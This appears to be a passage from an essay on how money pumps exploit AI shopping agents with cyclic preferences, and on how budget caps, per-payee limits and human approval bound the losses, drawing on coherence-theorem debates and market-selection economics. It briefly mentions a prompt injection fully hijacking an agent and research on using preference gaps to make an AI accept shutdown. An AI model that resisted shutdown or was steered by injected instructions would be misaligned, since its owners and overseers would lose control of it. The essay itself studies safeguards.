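An agent that stakes $1,200 once on such tickets loses $200. A $1,200 budget cap would therefore limit the loss from this mistake to $200, provided the winnings don't restore the budget. If they do, the agent can stake the $1,000 it got back, then $833, and so on. After ten rounds it has about $194 left.

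In the refund pump, the agent loses 1/101 of what it spends, so a $1,000 budget that ignores refunds limits the loss to $9.90, or $9 in whole swaps. With the $1 exchange fee, the agent loses everything it spends, because none of the fee is refunded.

The agent's escrow is only one possible denominator. Another is the money the ticket seller has to set aside, which here is $0.40 per ticket because the seller receives $0.60 and may have to pay out $1. Other measures treat both sides alike and divide by the total of the prizes or by the largest prize.

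| The $0.20 loss divided by | Amount | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's escrow | $1.20 | 1/6 |
| The seller's escrow | $0.80 | 1/4 |
| All the prizes | $2.00 | 1/10 |
| The largest prize | $1.00 | 1/5 |

Measuring an exploiter's profit against the money it must set aside can change which bets it would offer. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, consider three outcomes of which exactly one will happen, such as a win for one of three horses. An agent will pay $0.60, $0.70 and $0.20 for tickets that each pay $1 if that horse wins. A seller who sells all three collects $1.50, pays out $1 and keeps $0.50. The seller must set aside the most it could lose on each ticket, which is $0.40 + $0.30 + $0.80 = $1.50 in total, so the rate of profit is 1/3. If the seller leaves out the third ticket, the guaranteed profit falls to $0.30, but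 the amount set aside falls to $0.70, so the rate of profit rises to 3/7.

A seller who is short of capital would therefore offer two tickets. If the agent's budget is the tighter limit, the seller does better by offering all three, because the agent then loses a third of what it stakes, compared with 3/13 on the first two alone. A second agent that pays $0.50 for every ticket also loses a third of its stake. Under the same budget cap, both agents' owners face the same loss, but a seller earns more from the first agent for each dollar the seller has to set aside.

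When an owner has set a budget cap, it is useful to measure the agent's loss as a fraction of its escrow, because the cap limits how much the agent can put up. If the agent has several unrelated inconsistencies, an exploiter can take the most by spending the whole budget on the worst one, because a mixture of bets has a loss rate between the lowest and highest rates of the individual bets.

With only a per-transaction limit, losses can add up across transactions. Suppose the limit is $100 and the agent spends $100 on each of the two rain tickets. The winning ticket pays $166.67, so the agent loses $33.33. It loses another $33.33 for each additional city where the seller offers the same bets and the agent makes the same mistake about the weather.

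### Foresight and stopping

All these bounds apply to an agent that keeps trading until an external limit stops it. An agent that reasons backward from the last offer can lose less, as the headphone example showed, and a budget cap may help it do so by ensuring that there is a last offer.

Suppose the agent knows that its $100 budget allows at most 100 swaps at $1 each, and that the seller will leave after any refusal. It would accept the 100th swap, since it prefers each new pair to the one before. It would refuse the 99th, because accepting would take it two steps round the cycle, to a pair it likes less than the one it has. It would accept the 98th, because it knows it would refuse the next one. Its choices alternate in this way back to the first swap, which it would refuse. With a budget of $99, it would accept the first swap, refuse the second and lose $1.

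An agent that plans ahead can still lose money to a pump. Gustafsson describes a "naive" chooser that picks the best plan available without asking whether it will stick to it. It may plan to trade A for C and C for B, then stop. Once it has B, it pays to get A back because it prefers A to B. A shopping agent that makes a new plan after every purchase could lose money in this way.

Foresight also depends on information that a shopper rarely has. Gustafsson counts a money pump as evidence of irrationality only if the agent knows the whole sequence of offers in advance, because a rational agent can still be exploited by somebody who knows more. But the owner loses the same amount whether or not the agent is irrational.

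Gustafsson's upfront pump, in which the agent pays to avoid the later offers, works even on an agent with perfect foresight. A per-transaction limit is unusually effective against it because the seller collects everything in one payment at the start. A $100 limit reduces the loss in the $1,000,000 version to $100 each time. If the seller can repeat the pump, the budget cap again determines the total loss.

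A simpler defence is for the agent to remember what it has given up and refuse to pay to get it back. It can still swap A for C and C for B, but it won't buy A back, so it stops after losing $2. With *k* products in the cycle and a fee of *f* per swap, it loses at most (*k* − 1)*f*, whatever its budget. In the refund example it would lose $2 instead of $9 or $900.

This rule departs from one of Gustafsson's assumptions, that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still obtain and not on how it got there. An agent following the rule sometimes refuses a trade it prefers. Philosophers may fairly criticise that as a model of rationality, but the refusal still saves the agent's owner money. In practice, the rule works only if the agent recognises the product, so a seller can keep the agent swapping by bringing out a new model every week.

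A monthly cap limits only the rate of loss, but an owner who checks the statements can also roughly limit the total. Suppose a $50 cap renews automatically, and each month the owner has a one in four chance of spotting the problem and cancelling the mandate. The pump then runs for four months on average, so the expected loss is at most $200. The owner is probably less likely to notice the problem if the cap is lower, though.

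### Several sellers

The defences that rely on recognising a pump work best when one seller runs it. If three shops each sell one kind of headphones, an agent with cyclic preferences can pay a little at each shop in turn. None of the shops has to know about the cycle, and each may think it made an ordinary sale. The agent can't reason backward from the last offer because it doesn't know which shop will make the next one.

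Blocking bad sellers doesn't help much either. An agent that refuses to deal with any shop that has cost it $2 can still lose $100 to 50 shops. The agent's memory of what it has given up would still protect it, but only if that memory covers every shop and every wallet.

Limits set separately for each payee have the same gap. Dakota lets an owner cap what the agent pays each payee, and a mandate can name up to 32 payees. With 32 payees capped at $500 each and no overall limit, the agent could spend $16,000. Adding a payee would raise the amount the agent can spend, even if no cap changes. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee to an existing mandate unless the mandate also has an overall ceiling on the amount or the number of payments. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

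According to Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget (ALPHA)*, the service measures spending against both kinds of cap, and a payment must satisfy both. An overall cap of $1,000 limits the agent's total payments to that amount, whether it deals with two shops or all 32.

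## Agent and guardrail considered as one decision-maker

A budget cap limits what a money pump can take but does not change the agent's preference cycle. An approval rule could do more, because a seller dealing with a shopping agent also needs its wallet to allow the payment, and perhaps a person to confirm it. We can therefore treat the agent and its guardrail as a single decision-maker, the composite. If the composite has no preference cycle, nobody can run a money pump on it, even if the agent alone still has a cycle.

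### Which system has to be coherent?

Coherence arguments are usually about behaviour. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, treats a preference as a disposition to choose one option over another and takes no position on how the system works inside. On this definition, the composite of agent and guardrail prefers B to C if it would give up C for B when a seller offers the swap. A refusal counts the same whether it comes from the language model, a rule in the wallet or the owner's tap on a phone.

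Selection pressure also acts mostly on the agent and guardrail together. The owner loses money only on payments that go through, and will judge a shopping service by those. If an agent would pay $1,000 for a worthless swap but never gets permission, its owner has to deal with little more than some annoying requests.

However, the agent and its guardrail can be separated. A company might take a model that worked well under a $50 limit and give it a $5,000 one, or a developer might sell the same model to a customer who sets no limits. In either case, the model keeps its preference cycle but no longer has the approver. Developers also train the model without each customer's guardrail. The composite is therefore the right system to examine when predicting what this owner will lose, but the agent's own preferences matter when predicting what will happen if somebody changes the limits.

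### Approval of every trade

Suppose the shopping agent still prefers headphones A to B, B to C and C to A, but now a person must approve every swap. The approver cares only about sound and ranks A first, B second and C third. A swap goes through only if both the agent and the approver strictly prefer the new pair. The fees are too small to change either one's preferences.

| Offered swap | Agent | Approver | Result |
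|---|---|---|---|
| A for B | Refuses | Would refuse | Keeps A |
| A for C | Accepts | Refuses | Keeps A |
| B for A | Accepts | Accepts | Gets A |
| B for C | Refuses | Would refuse | Keeps B |
| C for A | Refuses | Would accept | Keeps C |
| C for B | Accepts | Accepts | Gets B |

The composite can move from C to B and from B to A, but it then stays at A, so the seller can collect at most two fees.

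This works for any number of products. Write *x* ≻<sub>agent</sub> *y* if the agent strictly prefers *x* to *y*, and likewise for the approver. The composite's preferences are those the two share:

*x* ≻<sub>composite</sub> *y* if and only if *x* ≻<sub>agent</sub> *y* and *x* ≻<sub>approver</sub> *y*

If the composite had a cycle in its preferences, the approver would have the same cycle, because the approver shares every preference the composite has. So if the approver has no cycle, neither does the composite. The proof assumes nothing about the agent, so it holds even if a prompt injection has taken the agent over completely.

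To rule out a money pump, the approver has to compare products and money together. In the original pump, the agent goes from A and $100 to C and $99, then to B and $98, then to A and $97. An approver who strictly preferred each new combination to the last, and also preferred A with $100 to A with $97, would have cyclic preferences. An approver who ignores the fees does not protect against every seller. If the approver is indifferent between two identical pairs of headphones and approves swaps when indifferent, the agent could keep paying to exchange one pair for the other.

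An allowlist can't replace such an approver, because it permits a swap from A to C as readily as one from C to A. A second copy of the same model would probably have the same cycle and approve all three swaps. An approver with the opposite cycle would reject every swap the agent wanted, which would protect the owner from the pump but also prevent the agent from exchanging headphones.

### Approval above $50, and caps

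Most owners won't want to approve every $1 payment. If the wallet requires approval only for payments above $50, the agent and guardrail together have the same preferences as the agent alone for payments below $50, including any cycles.

The approver may fail to stop a cycle even when it includes a large payment. Suppose the agent swaps A for C and then C for B, paying $1 each time without asking anyone. The seller then offers to trade A back for B plus $60. If the approver thinks A's better sound is worth $60, they will approve, and the agent can start again. Each round costs $62. The approver's own preferences aren't cyclic, and each of their decisions is reasonable, but they don't see the two swaps that made the $60 upgrade necessary. They would catch the cycle if they asked what the agent owned before those swaps.

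A budget cap, however, makes the composite's choices depend on how much it has already spent. With a $10 cap and $1 swaps, the agent goes round the cycle three times, then makes a tenth swap and ends with C. The composite then refuses to swap C for B, although it has made that swap three times before.

The loss remains even if we make this behaviour consistent by treating "C with $1 spent" and "C with $10 spent" as different options. In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley discusses an agent that pays to go from vanilla ice cream to strawberry, to chocolate and back to vanilla. The agent follows a dominated strategy if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about the sequence of trades itself. A shopper presumably cares about headphones and money rather than the sequence of trades, so the agent and its budget cap, taken together, are exploitable in the ordinary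 sense until the money runs out.

Once the ten swaps have used up the budget, the wallet also blocks good trades. Suppose a shop then offers a $5 case that is worth $50 to the owner. The wallet declines the purchase. Without the pump, the owner would have had the case and $5 left in the budget, so the pump has made them $55 worse off, in addition to leaving them with C instead of A. The $10 cap did limit the owner's spending, but not the value of the trades they missed.

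Hard limits can also violate the continuity axiom, because they treat some outcomes as too bad to risk at any odds. Suppose $50 remains in the budget, and an online service usually costs $2 but has a tiny chance of costing $60. A wallet that must hold enough to cover the highest possible price will block the purchase, so the agent has to use a rival service at a fixed $3. The agent pays the extra dollar even if the chance of a $60 bill is one in a billion, though many owners would accept that. Bales calls a similar pattern quasi-exploitation, because the system pays a fixed amount to avoid an arbitrarily small risk but is not certain to lose.

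### Preferences with gaps

Even when somebody approves every trade, the composite is not fully coherent. The agent prefers C to A and the approver prefers A to C, so the composite won't swap either for the other. Thornley calls this a preferential gap and distinguishes it from indifference by making one option slightly better. Somebody who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar, but somebody who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. A preferential gap violates completeness, so no utility function can represent the composite's preferences.

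An agent whose preferences don't rank every pair of options isn't necessarily exploitable. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a pizza committee that must agree unanimously to any change. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The committee won't swap one topping for the other, but it would accept a pizza with both. It will never pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the pizza it started with.

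Wentworth argues that any acyclic preferences over a finite set of options can be represented by such a committee, in which each member has a utility function and a change goes ahead only if it leaves every member at least as well off. The pizza committee needs two members, and more complicated preferences may need more. He gives financial markets as a real example. Each trader can refuse a trade, and what the market as a whole will accept depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. Nobody can easily exploit the market, but in general it has no single utility function. He adds that selection pressure usually doesn't work against this kind of dependence on history.

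One commenter on Thornley's essay challenged him to describe a sensible situation in which a powerful and economically useful system has incomplete preferences. A purchasing agent that needs its owner's consent seems to be an example, as does a company that requires two signatures on a cheque.

### The gains a veto refuses

Wentworth later changed his mind about such committees. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that a committee with gaps misses gains that all its members want, which gives it a reason to fill the gaps. Their example is a pizza that John and David must share, although they rank the toppings differently:

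| Rank | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Sausage | Sausage |
| Second | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
| Third | Mushroom | Pepperoni |
| Fourth | Anchovy | Mushroom |
| Worst | Cheese | Cheese |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

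They could agree in advance that John will allow the swap from mushroom to anchovy and David will allow the one from anchovy to pepperoni. Their joint ranking would then be complete: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. This might be a bad deal for David if offers of pepperoni are much more common than offers of anchovy, because he would keep losing his anchovy pizza. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making each promise take effect only with a certain probability, chosen so that the pair end up with anchovy as often as before. For example, if 100 evenings used to end with 40 mushroom pizzas, 30 anchovy and 30 pepperoni, they might now end with 30 mushroom, 30 anchovy and 40 pepperoni, which leaves both John and David better off on average.

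The same trick works whenever a system prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. Wentworth and Lorell show that a system with no such set of three options behaves like a utility maximiser. They conclude that a system with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to make commitments or change itself until its preferences are effectively complete.

The shopping composite misses gains in the same way. Suppose it holds A, and a shop offers to swap A for C, and then C for A with a free case. The approver refuses the first swap, and the agent would refuse the second if it still prefers C, so the composite keeps A without the case, though both prefer A with it. The agent's cycle causes a further loss that the approver can't prevent. If the composite starts with C and a shop offers A directly, the agent refuses, and the approver can't make the good trade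 happen because it can only veto.

### Thornley's rule

Thornley agrees that accepting only strictly better offers misses gains of this kind, but he denies that the remedy is to rank every option. A system with gaps in its preferences could instead adopt a rule never to choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Suppose it has no preference between A and C, or between C and a scratched copy of A. Without the rule, it might swap A for C and then C for the scratched A. The rule would allow the first swap but not the second.

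He also proves that the rule never makes a system act against its preferences, provided that the system knows all the coming offers, can reason backward from them and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose it turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires it to take Z, which would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and a system that looked ahead would never have turned down X for a choice between two worse options.

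The headphone composite does not satisfy the last condition. It prefers A to B and B to C, but it has no preference between A and C, because the agent's cyclic preferences rank C above A. Suppose the composite turns down A in order to choose between B and C, which is permissible because it doesn't consider C worse than A. The rule then forbids B, which is worse than A, so the composite has to take C. The approver has removed the cycle, but the composite can still be forced to take C when the agent and the approver both prefer B.

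Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, offers a rule that can handle this case without filling the gaps in the system's preferences. The system compares complete plans instead of single swaps and discards any plan it ranks below another available plan. In the headphones example, it ranks A above B and B above C, so it discards B and C and keeps A. Petersen proves that this rule avoids both sure losses and missed sure gains when the upcoming choices are known in advance, and he extends the result to many cases with uncertain outcomes. His proofs assume only that no cycle of weak preferences includes a strict one, so the preferences need not be transitive.

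The approver should therefore sometimes judge a shopping agent's sequence of trades as a whole. If the owner approves "swap A for C, then C for A with a case" as one deal, the agent and the owner can both compare the final result with what they have now, and they will agree. The second shop must also be bound to its offer, or the agent could be left with C.

Critics have questioned whether a system that follows such rules still has gaps in its preferences in any useful sense. In a comment on Thornley's essay, Steiner argues that an agent that keeps its choices consistent with its past ones will eventually look from the outside as if it had complete preferences. Petersen replies to this kind of worry with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the hay.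 He also proves that if new options keep appearing, some choices will remain arbitrary however many decisions the system makes, at least when its preferences are transitive and chance plays no part. Wentworth objects in a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the system still picks a plan at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete. This objection matters a great deal to anyone who, like Thornley, wants to use gaps to make an AI accept being switched off, but less to a shopper, whose money is safe either way.

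Bales suspects, contrary to Thornley, that an exploitation argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an advanced AI will behave, but he does not develop the point. It matters less for the AI and guardrail together than for the AI alone, because two parties with complete rankings will still produce gaps in their combined ranking whenever they disagree.

### Will refused gains put pressure on the composite?

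Wentworth and Lorell's argument shows that filling the gaps could make a committee better off, but not that anything will fill them. They point out that their committee is oddly inconsistent about the future, because John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest this could still describe a system whose designer or training process plans ahead for it. They also assume the members agree about which offers are likely to arrive, and that each has a utility function. An agent with a preference cycle has no utility function, so it isn't clear what such an agent would consider a fair bargain.

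Training could teach the agent itself to rank every pair of options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the data developers use to align models, because the people who supply it generally have to prefer one of two answers and can't say that the two are incomparable. A developer who adopted Thornley's approach to shutdown would want to preserve gaps in the agent's preferences, because, as Petersen notes, that approach relies on them.

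The guardrail is the easiest part of the composite to change. An owner who is tired of missing bargains can raise the approval threshold from $50 to $100, or turn off the wallet's approval requests, without having to sign a randomised contract with a language model. Either change fills gaps, because the agent's preference now settles the matter, but it also brings back the agent's cycle. An owner trying to stop missing gains could therefore undo the protection against sure losses.

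Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how common money pumps are. Suppose the veto costs the owner $4 a month in missed gains, and without it a pump could take up to $30 a month before reaching the budget cap. If a pump turns up in a fraction *q* of months, removing the veto pays as long as

$4 > *q* × $30

or *q* is below about 13%. If Laibson and Yariv are right that competition makes pumps rare, many owners would be better off removing it.

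However, owners are more likely to notice a loss than a missed gain. A statement shows ten pointless $1 payments but not the case the agent could have obtained through two swaps. A developer comparing thousands of purchase logs might find the pattern, as might a reviewer testing two services side by side. I expect refused gains to produce weaker pressure than visible losses of the same size, except when the veto also wastes the owner's time.

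### Planners, doers and wallets

People use similar arrangements on themselves. In 1981, the economists Thaler and Shefrin modelled a person as a farsighted planner and a series of shortsighted doers. The planner can't simply make the doer patient, but can limit the doer's spending, for example by putting money in a savings account that is locked until Christmas. The person then has money for presents in December, as the planner wanted, even though the doer is no more prudent than before.

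Precommitment can also work without an outside restriction. Petersen discusses "resolute" agents, which choose a plan and carry it out even if they would later prefer to deviate. A resolute shopping agent that planned to swap A for C and then stop would do so. The owner has to trust the agent to follow its plan, whereas a wallet can enforce the plan even if the agent's preferences change. A person's planner and doer also share a body and can't be separated, but a model can easily be given a new wallet.

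### Where the requirement goes

When somebody approves every trade, the approver has to be coherent instead of the agent, and the requirement is weaker. The approver must have no preference cycle over products and money together, but doesn't need to rank every pair of options. The owner is then safe from a money pump however incoherent the agent is. A dishonest seller has to fool the approver, so the protection is only as good as the approver's attention to each trade. The records of deployed agents bear on how reliably people give it.

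A budget cap needs only correct arithmetic to work, but it doesn't fix the agent's preferences, so the agent and cap together can still be exploited up to the limit. Most owners can accept that risk at $10. An owner who later raises the limit to $10,000 because nothing has gone wrong so far is risking far more, on an agent whose preferences may be no better than they were at $10.

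## Market models of whether agents with bounded losses survive

An AI agent whose spending cap limits its losses to a few dollars a month can still fall slightly further behind its rivals every month. Economists have long asked whether people who keep making costly mistakes eventually stop affecting the market. Most of their models describe traders who invest their own money, so the models are a better fit for an AI agent that trades from an account and reinvests its earnings than for a shopping agent whose owner tops up its funds.

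In 1939 Hall and Hitch reported that firms did not set prices by equating marginal cost with marginal revenue, which is what profit-maximising firms would do. Alchian in 1950 and Friedman in 1953 replied that markets would favour the firms that did maximise profit, as Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019) recount in *Market Selection with Differential Financial Constraints*. Economists later applied the same reasoning to traders, and this became the market selection hypothesis. Cao credits Friedman with the hypothesis in *Collateral Shortages, Asset Price and Investment Volatility with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, but Blume and Easley (2006) call that attribution incorrect in *The Market Organism*.

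### When accurate traders drive out the rest

Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved versions of the hypothesis. In these models, a trader vanishes if their consumption shrinks to zero in the long run, and otherwise survives. If all traders maximise expected utility, those whose beliefs are less accurate than another trader's vanish under three conditions.

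Markets must be complete, meaning that traders can buy a claim on any possible event and pledge all their future income to pay for it. Traders must be equally patient. The economy must be bounded, meaning that the total amount available to consume neither shrinks to nothing nor grows without limit. Traders' attitudes to risk do not affect who survives.

*The Market Organism* has a simple version in which the odds stay the same and nobody learns. Each trader has a survival index:

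*s* = ln *β* − Σ *p*(*x*) ln [*p*(*x*) / *b*(*x*)]

Here *β* is the trader's discount factor, the weight they put on next period's consumption relative to this period's. The sum, called relative entropy, measures how far the trader's beliefs *b* are from the true probabilities *p*, and is zero if they match. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes.

Suppose the event is the toss of a fair coin. A trader who knows the odds and has a discount factor of 0.96 has an index of −0.0408. An equally patient trader who believes that heads has a 60% chance has an index of −0.0612, and vanishes. If the second trader's discount factor were 0.98, however, their index would be −0.0406, and the accurate trader would vanish instead, because the mistaken trader would save enough to make up for the bad bets.

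Selection also depends on who else is in the market. If nobody knows the true odds, the trader whose beliefs are closest to them survives, and prices come to reflect that trader's mistaken beliefs. If every trading agent used the same flawed model and was equally patient, none would lose wealth to the others, so selection would not remove the flaw.

### How a wrong belief loses money

Suppose traders can buy tickets that pay $1 if a fair coin lands heads, or $1 if it lands tails. Accurate traders own nearly all the wealth, so each ticket costs $0.50. An agent with logarithmic utility divides its money in proportion to its beliefs. If it believes that heads has a 60% chance, it spends $60 of its $100 on heads and $40 on tails. It ends up with $120 if the coin lands heads and $80 if it lands tails.

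After one head and one tail, in either order, it has $96. Its wealth therefore shrinks at an average rate of

½ ln 1.2 + ½ ln 0.8 ≈ −0.0204

per toss, and halves about every 34 tosses. An accurate trader puts $50 on each side and always gets $100 back.

Each bet is fair, since the average of $120 and $80 is $100. The agent falls behind because its gains and losses multiply, and a 20% gain doesn't make up for a 20% loss. A few such agents would have long runs of luck and become very rich for a while, but each agent's wealth eventually shrinks towards zero with probability one.

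Now suppose a guardrail lets the agent bet only part of its wealth according to its beliefs and keeps the rest in cash.

| Share of wealth the agent may bet | $100 after heads | $100 after tails | Tosses until its wealth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $120 | $80 | 34 |
| 50% | $110 | $90 | 138 |
| 10% | $102 | $98 | 3,465 |
| 1% | $100.20 | $99.80 | about 346,600 |

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) estimates how long a trader with slightly wrong beliefs can keep a large share of the market against an accurate rival. The time is roughly proportional to 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the size of the error, because the rate of loss depends roughly on the square of the error. Cutting the stake to a tenth therefore makes the decline about a hundred times slower.

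The pressure never reaches zero, but its effect can be too slow to matter. The agent that bets 1% of its wealth would take about 950 years to lose half of it at one toss a day, but about eight months at one toss a minute. A percentage limit may therefore protect an agent that trades occasionally but leave a high-frequency trader under real pressure.

The same limit protects less well against a money pump, because a sure loss shrinks only in proportion to the stake. The agent that overpays for both rain tickets loses a sixth of its stake every round. Its wealth halves in about four rounds if it stakes everything each time and in about 41 rounds if it stakes a tenth, so the limit slows the decline only about elevenfold.

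### Losing a fixed number of dollars

Most spending caps are amounts of money and do not shrink or grow with the agent's wealth. Suppose an agent and its rival each start with *W* and earn a return of *r* per period, but the agent also loses *B* at the end of every period. After *t* periods the rival has

*W*(1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>

and the agent has

(*W* − *B*/*r*)(1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> + *B*/*r*

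The final term stops mattering as the two accounts grow. In the long run, the agent therefore has a fraction

1 − *B*/(*rW*)

of its rival's wealth, provided *B* is less than *rW*. With $10,000 each, a monthly return of 1% and a monthly loss of $50, the agent ends up with half as much as its rival. The amount *B*/*r*, here $5,000, is what somebody would have to invest at 1% to pay out $50 a month for ever. Losing $50 every month therefore has the same long-run effect as losing $5,000 at the start.

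| Monthly loss | Agent's wealth relative to its rival's after 5 years | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| $50 | 78% | 65% | 50% |
| $100 | 55% | 30% | Shrinks towards zero |
| $150 | 33% | Nothing left | Nothing left |

A loss of $100 a month uses up the agent's whole return, so it still has $10,000 after ten years, while its rival has about $33,000. The cap therefore has to be small compared with the agent's returns. A cap of $50 a month is small compared with a $10,000 account, but it lets the agent lose half of what the account earns. If the account held only $4,000, losing $50 a month would empty it in about thirteen and a half years.

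Owners may also raise the cap as the account grows. If the loss starts at $50 and rises by 0.5% a month, the agent's wealth grows at 0.5% a month instead of 1%, and its share shrinks towards zero. The return *r* must also be measured after any withdrawals. If both owners withdraw everything their agents earn, *r* is zero, and losses of $50 a month use up the $10,000 in 200 months.

### Income that creditors cannot reach

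An agent can also survive because it keeps receiving new money. In a complete market, traders can pledge all their future income, so a long enough run of bad bets can take everything they will ever earn. In Cao's model, lenders can seize only collateral. A trader who defaults loses the assets pledged for the loan but keeps their current and future income, and can trade again in the same period. All traders survive, including those who never correct their beliefs.

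In the proof, every trader has the option of defaulting and living on at least the lowest possible income, *e*, for ever. The trader's actual plan must seem at least as good to them. Nobody can ever consume more than the economy's maximum supply, *M*, so even a trader who expects to own everything tomorrow will accept only so much hardship today. With logarithmic utility, the trader's consumption in any period is at least

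*e* × (*e*/*M*)<sup>*β*/(1 − *β*)</sup>

This minimum can be very small. It is 1/512 with an income of 1, a maximum supply of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9. Actual consumption may be far higher, but Cao's theorem guarantees only that it will not shrink to zero.

A shopping agent with a monthly allowance is in a similar position to the trader. Its allowance is like the trader's income, and the budget cap keeps it from spending next month's money today. If the owner stopped topping up the account, the cap would not replace what the agent had already lost.

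Traders with wrong beliefs also continue to affect everyone else in Cao's model. In a special case where total income is constant, asset prices in complete markets eventually settle because the mistaken traders have vanished. With collateral limits, these traders remain, and prices keep changing as wealth moves between them and the others. A limit that protects one agent's owner might similarly leave other buyers and sellers to deal with a mistaken agent indefinitely.

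### Wider access can ruin an agent

Allowlists limit what an agent may trade rather than how much it may lose. Guerdjikova and Quiggin study markets in which traders differ in which assets they may trade. In their main model, everyone trades once, at the start. They find that repeated trading complicates the conditions for survival but preserves their main conclusions.

An investor who has a steady income and may only buy bonds has no odds to misjudge. They survive if they are as patient as everybody else, although they miss the income they could have earned by insuring other people. If a new rule also lets them bet on the coin, they need a belief about the odds of heads. If this belief is less accurate than those of the equally patient traders already betting, they vanish with probability one. Learning the odds from experience does not save them if their rivals already know the odds.

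Guerdjikova and Quiggin give the example of employees who move from a pension that promises a fixed income to one in which they choose their own investments. Each employee may expect to gain from the wider choice, but those who misjudge the new assets could lose everything in the long run. An owner who adds unfamiliar sellers to an agent's allowlist takes a similar risk, even if the agent has done well with the existing ones.

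An allowlist helps only if it keeps the agent away from the things it misjudges. In the same model, restricted traders still vanish if their survival index, calculated for the events they can trade on, is lower than that of a less restricted rival. An agent that overpays for headphones would not benefit from being limited to three headphone shops.

Restrictions can also protect traders who are not subject to them. In one example, Bob can trade only bonds and insurance against his own unemployment, while Ann can trade on any combination of their jobs. If the economy's total income varies in ways that Bob can't trade on, Ann has to bear that risk. She then survives even if she misjudges the chance that they will both be unemployed, provided that she and Bob are equally patient and agree on the chance that Bob will be unemployed. In a market where most agents have strict guardrails, an agent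 without them might therefore survive despite some wrong beliefs, because the restricted agents may not take the other side of its trades.

### Slowing a loss and stopping it

*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) compares two ways of limiting trade. A transaction tax slows the rate at which traders lose wealth, while a borrowing limit caps how much they can lose. The tax is like a monthly spending cap that renews, and the borrowing limit is like a cap on total spending.

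Their simulations involve two kinds of people, whose incomes switch between 1/3 and 2/3. One kind has the high income whenever the other has the low one. The true chance of each outcome is 50%, but people of the second kind think they have a 55% chance of the low income, so they buy too much insurance against it. Over 100 periods in an unrestricted market, their average consumption falls from 0.493 to 0.432, and they build up debts of about three years' income. Their mistake reduces their welfare as much as a permanent 6.45% cut in consumption would.

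In the model, these people don't learn, so they have no reason to change their minds. After 50 periods of typical losses, they blame bad luck and still expect to prosper. An AI agent with a similar error might also attribute its losses to bad luck, so the losses alone would not prompt it to correct itself.

Blume and colleagues then look for the rule that works best in the worst case. They let both the true chance and people's beliefs vary between 45% and 55%, and they measure the welfare of whoever ends up worse off.

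| Rule | Gain in worst-case welfare over an unrestricted market, as a permanent rise in consumption |
|---|---|
| Tax on transactions | 13.9% |
| Borrowing limit of two years' income | 20.0% |
| Bonds only | 22.1% |

The best borrowing limit in the model is 36% of a year's income. If everyone held correct beliefs, people would borrow up to 33%, so this limit allows nearly all the useful borrowing and little else. The figures are only illustrative, but an owner could likewise set an agent's cap slightly above what it needs for good purchases.

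Restricting a market to bonds makes it perform worse when beliefs and the true chance are all close to 50%, because people in an unrestricted market can insure themselves fully and have little to bet about. A strict limit therefore makes most sense when an owner knows little about how well the agent chooses.

### Accurate agents can fall behind

In the bonds-only market, people who exaggerate their chance of a low income grow richer. They save against bad luck that comes less often than they expect, and their average consumption rises from 0.492 to 0.526. Although their wealth, looked at alone, would suggest that they had the better strategy, they are worse off than if both groups had held correct beliefs and been free to trade, because they put off too much consumption.

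Guerdjikova and Quiggin report that in another model of incomplete markets, by Beker and Chattopadhyay (2010), an agent with correct beliefs can vanish. In other cases of that model, they report, each agent's consumption repeatedly comes close to zero. Coury and Sciubba (2012), also studying incomplete markets, show that one can always construct an equilibrium in which an agent with wrong beliefs survives, although everyone then consumes exactly what they would in some equilibrium where all beliefs are correct.

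Spending limits make markets incomplete by preventing some trades that agents would otherwise make. These results mean that such limits may do more than weaken the pressure towards accurate beliefs. The surviving agent might be the one that saves most or takes the right amount of risk for that market, even if its beliefs are less accurate than those of other agents.

Agents that learn from experience can also vanish while improving. Easley and colleagues compare trading programs by their regret, which is how far the logarithm of a program's wealth falls below that of the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight. A program survives only if its regret stays within a constant amount of every competitor's. A program whose regret grows only in proportion to the logarithm of time still vanishes against a Bayesian learner that starts with a finite list of possible odds that includes the true odds.

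However, the Bayesian learner is fragile if the true odds are missing from its list. It then settles on the closest alternative and eventually vanishes against a slower learner that keeps improving. Easley and colleagues estimate that halving the error lets the flawed learner survive roughly four times as long against an accurate competitor, eight times as long against one with logarithmic regret, and sixteen times as long against one whose regret grows with the square root of time. A small error therefore does an agent little harm while its competitors are still learning too.

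### Competition among sellers

In all these models, traders can lose money through bad bets. A money pump also needs a seller who can charge for each swap, which competition makes difficult, as the opening section explained. To illustrate the theorem he and Yariv proved, Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describes a consumer who has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after.

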